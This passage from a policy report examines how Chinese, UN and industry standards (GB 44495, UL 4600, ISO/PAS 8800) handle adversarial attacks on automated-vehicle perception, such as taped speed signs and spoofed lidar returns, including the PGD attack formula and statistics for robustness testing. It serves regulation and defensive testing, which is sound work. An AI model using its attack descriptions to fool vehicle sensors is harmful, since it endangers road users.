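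- **Wireless channels.** Clause 7.2.3 requires integrity protection for external wireless channels. In 2022 the subcommittee explained that this applied only where the communication protocol could support it, and not to links between wireless sensors and equipment in the car. A lidar's laser pulses are not a communication protocol at all.
- **Access to components.** The draft required components that communicate directly with the outside to prevent unauthorised privileged access. The subcommittee exempted sensors that use short-range radio.
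- **Malicious data.** The draft required cars to recognise malicious V2X, diagnostic and proprietary data. The manufacturer decides what counts as malicious and gives the testers a list.

The last of these is the closest in principle to a defence against perception attacks, because the car has to judge whether a message's content is believable as well as who sent it. But it applies only to messages, so it doesn't cover road signs. *C-V2X Vehicle Malicious Data Identification Capability Test Method* (Wang Huasen, Qin Kongjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a test system for V2X data that includes a satellite-navigation simulator. Three of the four researchers work at the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, which co-led the drafting of GB 44495. Test organisations could use the same kind of equipment to check how a car responds to a false position, but the subcommittee's explanation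 of the technical requirements doesn't mention satellite navigation. No. 155, by contrast, gives satellite messages as an example of what an attacker might spoof.

Tests involving short-range wireless must take place in an environment free of radio interference. This makes the results repeatable, but the tests can't show how the car copes with jamming.

The criteria for deciding whether two vehicles are the same type also omit cameras, lidars and the neural networks that interpret their data. They cover the central gateway, the update system, the mobile connection, the external interfaces and the address of the manufacturer's cloud platform. A manufacturer could therefore switch to a perception network that is easier to fool without a new cybersecurity test, as long as the electronic architecture and security measures stayed the same.

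### Automated driving and driver assistance

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It excludes automated parking, for which MIIT published a separate draft in October.

According to MIIT's explanation, as summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the standard has three parts. First, the manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life and keep a safety file, which resembles the UN's safety case. Second, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Third, inspectors review the company's processes and safety file, then confirm the results with tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

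MIIT says the standard covers the core technical requirements of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and adds common test scenarios suited to Chinese roads. As under the UN rules, a car that brakes for a false obstacle arguably does worse than an attentive driver, and such an obstacle would fit naturally in the test scenarios. But the guide's summary of MIIT's explanation doesn't mention spoofing, interference or robustness against adversarial examples.

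Level 2 systems, which Chinese rules call combined driver assistance, have their own mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026. MIIT is consulting on another for parking assistance systems. GB 44495 also applies to cars with these systems, even though the driver is responsible for watching the road, because its drafters wrote it for every level of automation.

Another planned standard could lead to approval tests that include altered signs. In September 2026, the Ministry of Public Security began consulting on mandatory tests of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require vehicles to pass such a test before admission. A speed limit test would show whether a car reads ordinary signs correctly, and testers could easily add a strip of tape to a sign. The draft law would also let authorities order manufacturers to suspend an automated driving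 function that presents a safety risk, which could help after someone publishes a new attack.

### MIIT's admission rules

MIIT's 2021 opinions on admitting connected vehicles require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity, software updates, functional safety and SOTIF. Before production, they must also define where the system is meant to operate and assess its safety themselves. These duties cover both cybersecurity and safety, and a perception attack might fall under either, although the guide's summary of them doesn't specifically mention sensors.

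Automated vehicles have so far entered the market through a pilot programme that MIIT and three other ministries launched in November 2023. The first approvals, on 15 December 2025, went to two level 3 cars, Changan's Deepal SL03 and a version of the Arcfox Alpha S. MIIT gave these approvals before any mandatory standard for automated driving systems existed, so it can examine a vehicle's perception without one.

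In August 2026, MIIT and three other agencies announced a one-year enforcement campaign to examine whether manufacturers have adequately tested driver assistance and automated driving and have adequate protections for AI safety. The campaign also covers foreseeable misuse and the completeness of logs. Inspectors could ask about adversarial examples as part of AI safety, but no mandatory standard defines what counts as adequate.

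Some local rules, such as Xinjiang's measures of September 2026, steer road tests of automated vehicles away from places with strong electromagnetic interference. This is sensible for an early trial, but it does not stop an attacker from bringing a transmitter to any road.

### Recommended standards and draft AI guidance

China's versions of the two ISO standards that bear on perception attacks are recommended, not mandatory. GB/T 43267 covers SOTIF, and GB/T 46194 adopts ISO/SAE 21434 without changes, so the disagreements between its feasibility scales apply in China too. Two voluntary 2023 standards from the China Society of Automotive Engineers cover perception in more detail. One describes how to analyse the triggering conditions of perception systems, and the other how to test those systems in passenger cars. They could help engineers find road signs that a camera misreads, but as SOTIF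 standards they don't obviously require anyone to search for them as an attacker would.

Other standards mention sensors for different reasons. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that the recommended standard on vehicle data requires manufacturers to match the settings of cameras and radar to the precision each function needs. This requirement protects data about people and places but does not check whether a sensor is being fooled. Two mandatory standards due in October 2027 cover the security of "spatiotemporal" data, including the systems that sense it. The Ministry of Natural Resources organised them, and they appear to deal mainly with mapping data.

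Beijing has come closer to addressing the deception of perception systems. In 2025 its market regulator consulted on a local standard, *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms*, which treats perception itself as a security matter, although local standards are only recommendations. A separate Beijing draft on track tests for passenger cars, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, keeps the usual separation between perception and security. It has tests for recognising traffic signals, obstacles and pedestrians, and an annex on night and bad weather, but its only heading on security testing concerns V2X communication.

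The most important drafts are six proposed guidance documents on AI in vehicles, which the national subcommittee published on 10 November 2026. One sets out security requirements and test methods for vehicle AI, and others cover risk assessment and the testing of systems in which a single network turns images into driving decisions. Comments close on 10 December. As GB/Z documents, they would not be binding, but they could supply definitions and test methods for adversarial examples that a later mandatory standard could adopt.

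### False lidar returns under the Chinese rules

Suppose a manufacturer applies in August 2027 to sell a new level 3 car with a roof-mounted lidar, and a published attack can make that lidar report a nonexistent vehicle a few metres ahead.

Under GB 44495, the lidar is a key element because the car relies on it to brake. The attacker's laser is outside the car, but the risk assessment has to consider interactions with external systems, so a careful analyst would include the laser. On some of the scales in GB/T 46194, the risk would rate so low that the manufacturer might decide to take no measures against it.

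If a manufacturer decides to treat the risk of a laser deceiving its lidar, clause 6.4 requires a measure beyond those in the published clauses of chapter 7, which would help little. The manufacturer could vary the timing of the lidar's pulses or check the lidar against a camera, and would have to test the result. The official testers would read the manufacturer's explanation but would not aim a laser at the car. The subcommittee explained in 2022 that assessors would review any measures beyond the technical requirements without testing them. The final text is consistent with this, because it limits the official tests to the requirements of chapter 7.

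Under GB 44721, an inspector reading the safety file could also ask how the car distinguishes a real obstacle from a false one. But if the common test scenarios contain only real obstacles, the car can pass them all without being able to make that distinction.

Manufacturers must therefore be able to justify their response to the attack if they identify it, but may never be asked about it if they don't. The UN rules have much the same effect.

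### Fixed tests or process audits?

Fixed tests have an advantage when a manufacturer's documents are incomplete, because an auditor who can't review the full risk assessment can still send the car a forged command. During the 2022 trials, the subcommittee found that the foreign teams at some joint ventures did not give their Chinese colleagues the full risk assessments. Fixed tests also leave less room for some assessors to be stricter than others, as can happen under No. 155.

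China's mandatory standards are slow to change. GB 44495 took almost five years from the first meeting to publication, while a new attack on a camera can spread in days. The project group also decided that a mandatory standard should reflect what is widely achievable and need not represent the most advanced technology. By that reasoning, a test that few current cars could pass would have to wait, even if it exposed a serious danger.

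A UN audit can respond to a new threat sooner than China's fixed tests can, because a UN authority may test any measure that the manufacturer has documented, including one against a threat that Annex 5 doesn't list. In China, the equivalent measure is reviewed only on paper. Two things narrow this difference. A UN assessor has to think of the threat before testing for it, and a Chinese manufacturer's risk assessment partly determines which fixed tests apply.

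China could combine specific tests with a general duty to manage risk more easily than the UN could, because GB 44495 already contains both. A test for false lidar returns would be the best first addition. A laboratory can specify the laser, distance and pulse timing, and manufacturers could realistically pass by using existing defences such as varied pulses. A test for tape on road signs is harder to standardise, because a car that resists one pattern may still misread another.

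## What must manufacturers argue under safety-case and AI safety standards?

Manufacturers that follow a safety-case standard choose their own tests but must explain why the results show the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers physical attacks but leaves most of information security to other standards. ISO's newer documents on AI and automated driving add methods for developing and checking perception software, but a company still needs ISO/SAE 21434 to rate attackers. No UN, EU, US federal or Chinese vehicle rule appears to require UL 4600 or the newer ISO documents.

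### How a safety case works

A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car obeys the speed limit". Evidence includes test results, engineering analyses and records from the road. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. No single test could support a claim as broad as the one about speed limits, so manufacturers divide it into narrower claims until a test or an analysis can support each of them.

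University of York guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems starts with the operating context. The team defines what the system will do by itself, then the conditions it will work in, and these definitions limit the rest of the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces UL 4600's definition of a safety case to a British defence standard, under which the case covers only predetermined uses in a given environment.

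A manufacturer might therefore try to exclude altered signs, as it might exclude heavy snow. But a car can detect snow and stop, whereas it may not notice that someone has altered a sign.

Safety cases can also include reasons to doubt their own claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, provides a template for a sensor that uses machine learning and templates for "argument defeaters". A defeater is a reason a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine.

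### What UL 4600 covers

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, issued UL 4600 in April 2020. The third edition, from March 2023, added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard applies to levels 4 and 5, and to the parts of level 3 that don't involve the driver. It would not cover the Teslas fooled by McAfee and by Nassi and colleagues, because those cars had only driver assistance.

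The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) separates safety from security differently than ISO 21448 does. It leaves out the details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some points that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. But it includes "physical attacks (e.g., physical sensor damage)" and reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, whereas ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse and use intended to cause harm.

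Putting tape on a sign is a physical attack, although it damages no sensor. A manufacturer could argue that the attack targets the road, not the vehicle. UL's definition of the "item" makes that argument harder to make, because the item can include infrastructure that materially affects the vehicle's safety. In a risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434, however, the sign is outside the item's boundary.

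Aiming a laser at a lidar is also a physical attack, but a manufacturer could classify it as an information security matter and leave it to the security plan. Projecting an image of a pedestrian is arguably foreseeable abuse. The scope statement mentions none of the three cases, and its only example of a physical attack is sensor damage, which a vehicle can often detect.

### Prompts and perception claims

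Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists four grades of prompt:

- **Mandatory.** The manufacturer must address the topic.
- **Required.** The manufacturer must address it unless it doesn't apply to the vehicle.
- **Highly recommended.** The manufacturer can omit it but has to give a good reason.
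- **Recommended.** The manufacturer can omit it without explanation.

Manufacturers address a topic by giving an argument and evidence, not by passing a set test. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". The lists are not exhaustive. UL expects manufacturers to add anything else relevant to their vehicle and its operational design domain, so a manufacturer can't defend omitting altered signs merely by pointing out that no prompt mentions them.

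The standard has separate claims on sensing, perception and machine learning, in sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the December 2019 voting draft. The first edition was almost identical to that draft, according to the Internet Archive's record of the draft, UL (2019). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examines the claim that perception performs acceptably. The manufacturer has to support this claim with at least two measures: the rate at which the system misses real objects and the rate at which it detects objects that don't exist. The manufacturer can also add "other relevant metrics".

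A false lidar return and a projected pedestrian both make the system detect an object that doesn't exist, so they would count as errors if the tests included them. An altered sign may not count as an error, because the sign exists and the camera has detected it. A manufacturer that counts only missed and non-existent objects would record a success even if the car read 35 as 85, so it would have to measure misreadings as well.

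Error rates from ordinary driving are as poor a guide to deliberate attacks here as in SOTIF. UL 4600 may make this weakness harder to see, because a rare attack barely changes an item's total risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* says that acceptability under the standard depends on the item's overall risk, and that adding up the total risk is a highly recommended prompt.

### Who checks the safety case, and who uses the standard?

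*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the manufacturer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical content. The manufacturer doesn't have to show the case to the public or to any outside body. The guide dates from 2021, and the standard's second edition has since changed the role of independent assessment.

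The manufacturer must keep a hazard log, a list of the hazards it has identified. An assessor can trace altered signs from the log to a claim and then to a test report, and will notice if the report is missing. But if the log omits altered signs, the assessor has to notice the omission with the help of the prompts or knowledge of published attacks.

Edge Case Research (2020), which developed UL 4600 with Underwriters Laboratories, listed Aurora, Argo AI, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and several insurers among the standard's supporters. A company can support the standard without conforming to it, so Baidu's place on the list doesn't show whether anyone there has argued that its Apollo software can withstand false lidar returns. The robotaxi company Waymo was more reserved, calling UL 4600 a "suggested standard" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

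A manufacturer could use UL 4600 to organise the safety case that UN Regulation No. 185 or the SELF DRIVE Act would require, but the relevant authority would judge that safety case against its own rules.

### A sample argument for the altered sign

Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxi can cope with altered speed-limit signs. Its main claim is that an altered sign won't make the car exceed the legal limit by more than 10 mph. The argument is that the car speeds only if the camera misreads the sign and the later checks accept the misreading. A short version might look like this:

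| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reads altered signs correctly | Tests on 300 altered signs with no misreadings | The attacker uses a pattern that nobody tested |
| The map catches a misread limit | A survey comparing the map with real roads | The limit is temporary and not on the map |
| The car rejects a sudden large increase in the limit | Software tests with false limits | The attack causes no sudden increase |
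| The company finds altered signs quickly | Records of disagreements between cars and the map | A car crashes before anyone reacts |

The evidence is strongest for the check that rejects large increases. It is an explicit rule in ordinary software, so it works the same way for every pattern of tape. Engineers can test it thoroughly without knowing how the camera was fooled.

The camera tests are much weaker evidence, though they look convincing. If the true rate of misreading were 1%, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The company could therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, provided the 300 signs are a random sample of those the car will meet. That may be roughly true for graffiti and peeling stickers, but not for attacks, because an attacker will search for a pattern that makes the camera misread the sign.

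Combining the claims can mislead too. Let $M$ be the event that the camera misreads the sign and $A$ the event that the later checks accept the misreading. The probability that the car speeds is

$$P(M \cap A) = P(M)\,P(A \mid M).$$

Suppose a new pattern fools the camera half the time, and the checks miss 2% of misreadings on ordinary roads. The car then speeds at only 1% of the signs with that pattern. But the attacker can also choose a road where the checks miss nearly every misreading, so that $P(A \mid M)$ is close to 1.

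Roadworks are one such place. Suppose a temporary sign lowers the permanent limit from 55 mph to 35, and someone alters the sign so that the camera reads 55. The map agrees with the camera, and the car detects no sudden increase because it was already driving at 55. Both checks accept the misreading, and the car passes the road workers 20 mph too fast.

The argument is therefore weakest where it relies on the camera alone. The company could strengthen it more by making the car slow down when it detects cones or workers than by running more tests with tape, because the safety case would then have evidence that doesn't depend on the sign.

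### What the ISO documents on AI and automated driving add

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. Its scope lists three sources of risk: insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Attacks aren't listed, but misreading an altered sign can count as an insufficient output, whatever the cause.

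ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how to divide the work between standards for software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The team first decides which parts it can develop under ISO 26262 alone, then applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its trained model. The study left out ISO 21448 because the software had no complex sensors, but a system that reads road signs would need all three documents.

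Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 has a method for rating attackers, so a company that uses them with ISO/PAS 8800 still needs ISO/SAE 21434 to decide how feasible an attack is and whether to treat it. The AI team can then turn that decision into requirements for the neural network, its training data and its tests. This is a sensible division of work, but it depends on the security team including altered road signs in its assessment.

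The AI team itself has two opportunities to include deliberate attacks in its safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing these requirements on, among other things, a definition of the input space (the range of inputs the network has to handle) and any insufficiencies found during operation. If the team defines the input space to include signs with tape on them, the later steps should produce requirements and tests for such signs. A published attack on a car already in use could also count as an insufficiency found during operation.

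Someone still has to set an acceptable error rate for the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, and argues that existing standards don't provide this conversion for level 3 systems. The conversion is even harder for attacks, since nobody knows how often they will occur.

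ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing and testing whole automated driving systems. It developed from a 2019 industry paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, through a 2020 ISO report. The 2025 title drops the word "cybersecurity", which appeared alongside "safety" in the 2020 title. This doesn't determine what engineers must do, but it fits ISO's usual practice of leaving the detailed treatment of attacks to ISO/SAE 21434.

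A full standard may replace ISO/PAS 8800. In June 2026, ISO and the British standards body BSI presented a plan for "ISO 8800 (2029)" to WP.29's group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new standard would connect general AI standards with the needs of the car industry and support compliance with the EU AI Act and future UN requirements. Because of its link to the AI Act, the standard could cover the adversarial examples named in Article 15 of the act, but the published summary of the plan includes no commitment to this.

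### Guidance for regulators

Approval authorities have their own non-binding guidance. The 2021 report by ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) maps an automated car's functions to the hardware, software and AI techniques behind them, and describes how attackers can exploit those techniques. An assessor could use the map to find which functions depend on a neural network that someone might fool. The report recommends systematic security validation of AI models and data. A shorter JRC brief adds that vehicle test procedures need to account for the specific threats AI introduces.

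The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (January 2026) examined the cybersecurity of connected and automated vehicles and their supply chains. Its legal basis is a provision on critical supply chains, where the usual concern is that a supplier might misuse its access. Deception of perception systems is a separate problem, because tape can fool a camera even when its supplier is trustworthy.

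In June 2024, after more than three years of work by GRVA, WP.29 adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), or document 1182. The guidance recommends that developers take safety and security into account and that AI systems be validated and assessed before deployment, but it doesn't explain how an assessor should check whether a network resists deception. It also recommends that software updates not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. This could slow down a defence, because a manufacturer that retrains its sign reader against a new attack may need to go back to the authority first.

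The document has less weight than some of its supporters wanted. SAE International and the manufacturers' association OICA proposed adopting it as a formal resolution, but in January 2024 GRVA changed "resolution" to "guidance document" to reflect how mature the text was. That March, Canada and the European Commission thought WP.29 didn't need to endorse it yet.

### The disputed entry in the UN draft

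In March 2025 the United Kingdom, with Germany, proposed a separate working group on AI. The proposal, UNECE's *AI* (2025), gave as its reason that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how that AI was developed. WP.29 set up the group to review existing practice and write a reference document.

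By April 2026, the group had a catalogue of 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. OICA and the suppliers' association, CLEPA, submitted a version with 14. The next draft listed "adversarial input manipulation" as risk 6.1, among the risks that arise once a vehicle is in use. On 1 June, France asked the group to keep that risk, along with one about networks that produce inaccurate estimates of their uncertainty.

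France's request suggests that someone wanted to remove the entry, but the published summaries don't name anyone who objected to it. The industry's list of 14 may have omitted it, but the summary doesn't identify the omissions. The day after France submitted its comments, OICA and CLEPA asked in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for changes to several other risks, including deleting one on uneven performance and revising one on changing conditions. They also asked to reduce the table of risk management practices to references to standards. It is also unclear whether the United States included this entry among the passages it marked as outside the group's mandate.

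The group revised the draft during its June session and sent it to WP.29. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* described the draft as unfinished, and WP.29 gave the group another year, until June 2027. The summary of the submitted version doesn't mention adversarial inputs, so it doesn't show whether that version still includes the entry.

In July, the group's chairs supported a reorganisation, and a new draft in August moved the table of practices for each risk to an annex, with a more general discussion in the main text. This could weaken the advice on adversarial inputs even if the risk stays on the list, because an assessor may read the annex less closely.

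Under later drafting instructions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, anyone who wants to add or delete a risk must submit a change request for the whole group to consider, giving the original text, the revised text and the reasons. Anyone who objects to the adversarial entry would therefore have to explain why. Drafters are also instructed to avoid prescriptive guidance, so the finished document is more likely to name the risk than to set a test for it. The group planned meetings in October and November 2026, and another in Washington in late January 2027.

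### Can the manufacturer choose the attacks?

The main objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer decides which attacks to address. It could show that its car resists ten published attacks and leave out an eleventh that works. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that under UL 4600, whoever creates the safety case also defines what "safe" means. Even an honest manufacturer could omit important attacks, because engineers naturally think first of the ones they already know how to stop.

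An independent assessor checks the safety case and can catch sloppy work, such as claims without evidence and prompts without answers. The assessor is less likely to catch omissions, particularly if they are an employee who concentrates on completeness and traceability and no outsider reads the result. Review by a public authority, as under No. 185, is more independent, but that doesn't guarantee expertise. In March 2026, Sweden's representative was still asking WP.29 to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, according to UNECE's *AI informal group*.

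Manufacturers can better address altered signs with evidence from vehicles in service. Edge Case Research describes "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. One indicator could count how often the speed limit a car reads from a sign differs from the one on its map. A single mismatch proves little, but if fifty cars read a sign as 35 on Monday and the next fifty read it as 85 on Tuesday, the sign has probably changed, and the company can warn the rest of the fleet within minutes.

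This method works because the sign stays in place. A projected pedestrian may last less than a second, and an attacker can switch off a laser before the next car arrives. The indicators would show only that a few cars had braked for no obvious reason. They also can't reveal an attack before someone tries it, so they don't help the first victim.

The objection therefore holds for new attacks and brief ones. An authority could reduce the problem by making the manufacturer answer for some attacks that someone else chose. Independent testers could read the finished safety case, write their own defeaters and try them on the car. They could reasonably start with NHTSA's list of sensor threats in recommendation G.6.

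## Can adversarial robustness be written as a requirement that can be checked?

Independent testers can pass or fail a car only if someone has defined what counts as failing. A checkable requirement for robustness against adversarial examples has to state which attacks the car must withstand, what the car must not do, and how much testing is enough. Meeting it shows that the car can withstand a particular kind of attacker, but no test can show that nobody will ever fool the car.

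### Why "shall be robust to adversarial attack" can't be verified

This wording covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. One successful attack would show that a car fails the requirement, but no amount of testing could show that it complies. No car could meet the requirement as written, because someone could replace a 35 mph sign with a perfect copy of an 85 mph sign, and any working camera would read 85. Testers would have to decide for themselves which attacks are fair, so two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

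"Robust" is just as unclear. It could mean that the neural network never mislabels a video frame, that the car never displays the wrong speed limit, or that the car never speeds.

*Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), calls for AI systems in cars to demonstrate "maximum resilience" against manipulated training data and false inputs. Article 15 of the EU AI Act likewise asks for as much resilience as possible. These phrases can oblige a manufacturer to consider attacks, but they don't set a level of resilience that a laboratory can test for.

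### The parts of a checkable requirement

Suppose an authority wants a requirement for a cruise control that adopts whatever speed limit its camera reads. It might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Function and operational design domain | Cruise control that adopts speed limits from signs, on public roads, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
| Threat model | An attacker who can cover up to 10% of a sign with tape, has studied a car of the same model, and wants cars to speed |
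| System-level outcome | The car must not exceed the legal limit by more than 10 mph unless the driver confirms the new speed |
| Metric | The share of altered signs at which the car does so |
| Threshold | Less than 1% of randomly chosen patterns, and no repeatable failure found by searching |
| Test method | Drive past signs with patterns the manufacturer hasn't seen, then give an independent team 20 working days to find a pattern that works |
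| Confidence | 95% for the random patterns |
| Updating | Add newly published attacks within three months, and retest after any change to the sign reader |

The operational design domain can exclude the hardest cases from testing. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, is the final report on testing from PRISSMA, a French research project on automated transport that ran from April 2021 to April 2024. For one trial, it excludes roadworks from the domain, as well as roundabouts, because the test track had no roundabouts. These exclusions are reasonable for a trial, but if a requirement for cars on sale excluded roadworks, the cars would never be tested on altered temporary signs, which a map can't correct.

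The threat model needs a limit on what the attacker can change, or the attacker could replace the sign. It must also specify what the attacker knows. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, whose threat study was part of PRISSMA, distinguish white-box attacks, which use the inner workings of the network, from black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. A car can resist one kind but not the other. The risk ratings from a TARA can help an authority decide which attackers to write requirements for first.

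The example limits the car's speed and sets no accuracy target for the network. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a better camera network, a map, or a rule that rejects sudden increases. An accuracy score would also count reading 85 as 35 and reading 35 as 85 equally, although the first is a nuisance and perhaps a hazard to following traffic, while the second is what this attacker wants.

A metric needs a stated unit, such as errors per frame or errors per approach. A camera might capture 50 frames of a sign as the car approaches. If it misreads one frame on each approach, the error rate is 2% per frame, but a car that acts on that single frame fails on every approach.

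The same structure works for false lidar returns. The threat model could limit how many points the attacker adds and over what angle, and the rule could require that the car not brake hard on an empty road. A test with a projected pedestrian also needs to require that the car still brake for a real person in the same place. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass by making the car ignore all doubtful detections.

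### The trial audit by BSI and ZF

BSI and the German car-parts supplier ZF tried out requirements with pass marks in the traffic-sign audit that von Twickel reported. At the start of their project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, Silke Bargstädt-Franke of BSI told eeNews Europe that for this technology "testing standards cannot be developed on paper". The project published its results in December 2022.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes 50 requirements. The team derived them from existing safety and security standards and graded each one by the four risk levels of ISO 26262. For each requirement, an auditor chooses and justifies parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

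The team compared ten uses of AI in cars and chose a traffic-sign assistant that only shows signs to the driver. Its safety relevance was low, but it was simple to build and simple to attack. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on a public collection of German signs in 43 classes, and audited it against three requirements:

- **Worst-case performance.** The team set the pass mark at more than 90% accuracy and chose heavy rain as the worst case. The network's 79% in simulated rain was therefore a fail.
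- **Independent data.** The images used for training, testing and evaluation had to be separate. The network passed.
- **Explained decisions.** The team produced heat maps for 60 images in each class, showing which parts of an image had most influenced the decision. The maps pointed to the centre of the image, where the sign was, and the network passed.

The team then replaced the rain with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls the result back whenever the total change exceeds a budget $\varepsilon$:

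$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(M(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the error, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ the operation that pulls the result back within the budget. The resulting 21% was also a failure. The same kind of network had passed the explanation requirement, so relying on the right part of an image evidently doesn't make a network hard to fool.

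The audit shows that a vague demand for good worst-case performance can be turned into a pass-or-fail test, but the result depends heavily on the parameters. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose 90% only as an example and wanted experts to justify the figure for a real product. They gave the attack's budget as 0.3 without saying how to measure it. If each pixel can change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is easy to see. If 0.3 is the length of the whole change, $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2$, a person would probably not notice it. Two laboratories could therefore both run "PGD with a budget of 0.3" and test for very different attackers.

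They also tested a classifier on its own, but they trained it without the usual artificial variations in the images, so its poor score is weak evidence of how cars on sale would perform. They consider physical attacks more important to test, and wanted later audits to use real hardware.

The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations, according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security. BSI had described the earlier project as a first step towards a technical guideline, and in January 2025 it presented one to GRVA, titled *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*. The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists it only for an exchange of views. BSI has since drafted A5, a broader audit framework for AI in any industry, and invited comments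 until 31 August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

### What 300 clean tests can show

The 1% threshold in the example determines how many random patterns the testers need. If the car's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

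The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Testers can allow one failure, but they must decide this beforehand and run about 470 tests for the 1% threshold.

They also have to limit repeat attempts. If a car fails at exactly 1% of signs and its manufacturer can try ten times with new signs and submit the best run, the chance of a pass rises from 5% to about 40%.

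Test results can easily fail to be independent. If testers make ten patterns of tape and drive past each one 30 times without a failure, they have 300 successful results but only ten patterns, so the upper bound on the failure rate for a new pattern is about 26% rather than 1%. Alagarswamy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to data, warning against putting images from a video of one scene into both the training and test sets.

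### Why the bound fails against someone who searches

The bound holds only for patterns picked the way the testers picked them. Let $A$ be the set of patterns that the threat model allows, $D(a)$ the probability that the testers pick pattern $a$, and $f(a)$ the probability that the car speeds when it meets that pattern. The tests estimate

$$\sum_{a \in A} D(a)\,f(a),$$

but an attacker who searches well gets close to

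$$\max_{a \in A} f(a).$$

The average failure rate across all allowed patterns can be tiny even when the maximum for a single pattern is 1. Suppose one allowed pattern in a million fools the car every time. Three hundred random tests would have a 0.03% chance of including such a pattern. An attacker with a copy of the network could try a million random patterns on a computer and would have a 63% chance of finding one. Methods such as PGD need far fewer attempts because each step uses information from the last.

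More random tests don't solve this problem. Three million tests without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, but an attacker could still look for an input that causes a failure.

### Adaptive testing

Alternatively, the testers can search for attacks that work too. In adaptive testing, they study the particular car and its defences, try an attack, and use the result to choose the next one. Régnier and colleagues include a related method, border analysis, for finding the boundary between scenarios a system handles and those in which it fails.

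Testers need this freedom because some defences stop only the standard attacks. Gradient masking, one of the defences that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues survey, hides the slope that PGD follows. Patterns that fool the network may still exist, and an attacker can find them another way, for instance by computing them on a similar network without the defence. A laboratory that ran only PGD would overestimate the car's robustness.

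A successful search produces a pattern that anyone can check, so its result is conclusive. If the search fails, it shows only that this team, with this access, found nothing in 20 days. In a TARA, that would still support a claim that the attack takes a skilled person more than a month's work, where analysts would otherwise have to guess. But the result depends on the testers' skill, and a manufacturer that can choose its own testers has a reason to choose weak ones. The requirement should therefore specify the testers' qualifications, the information they receive and the published attacks they must at least attempt.

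### Certified bounds

Mathematical proof can cover attacks that no tester tries. A robustness certificate for an image $x$ guarantees that

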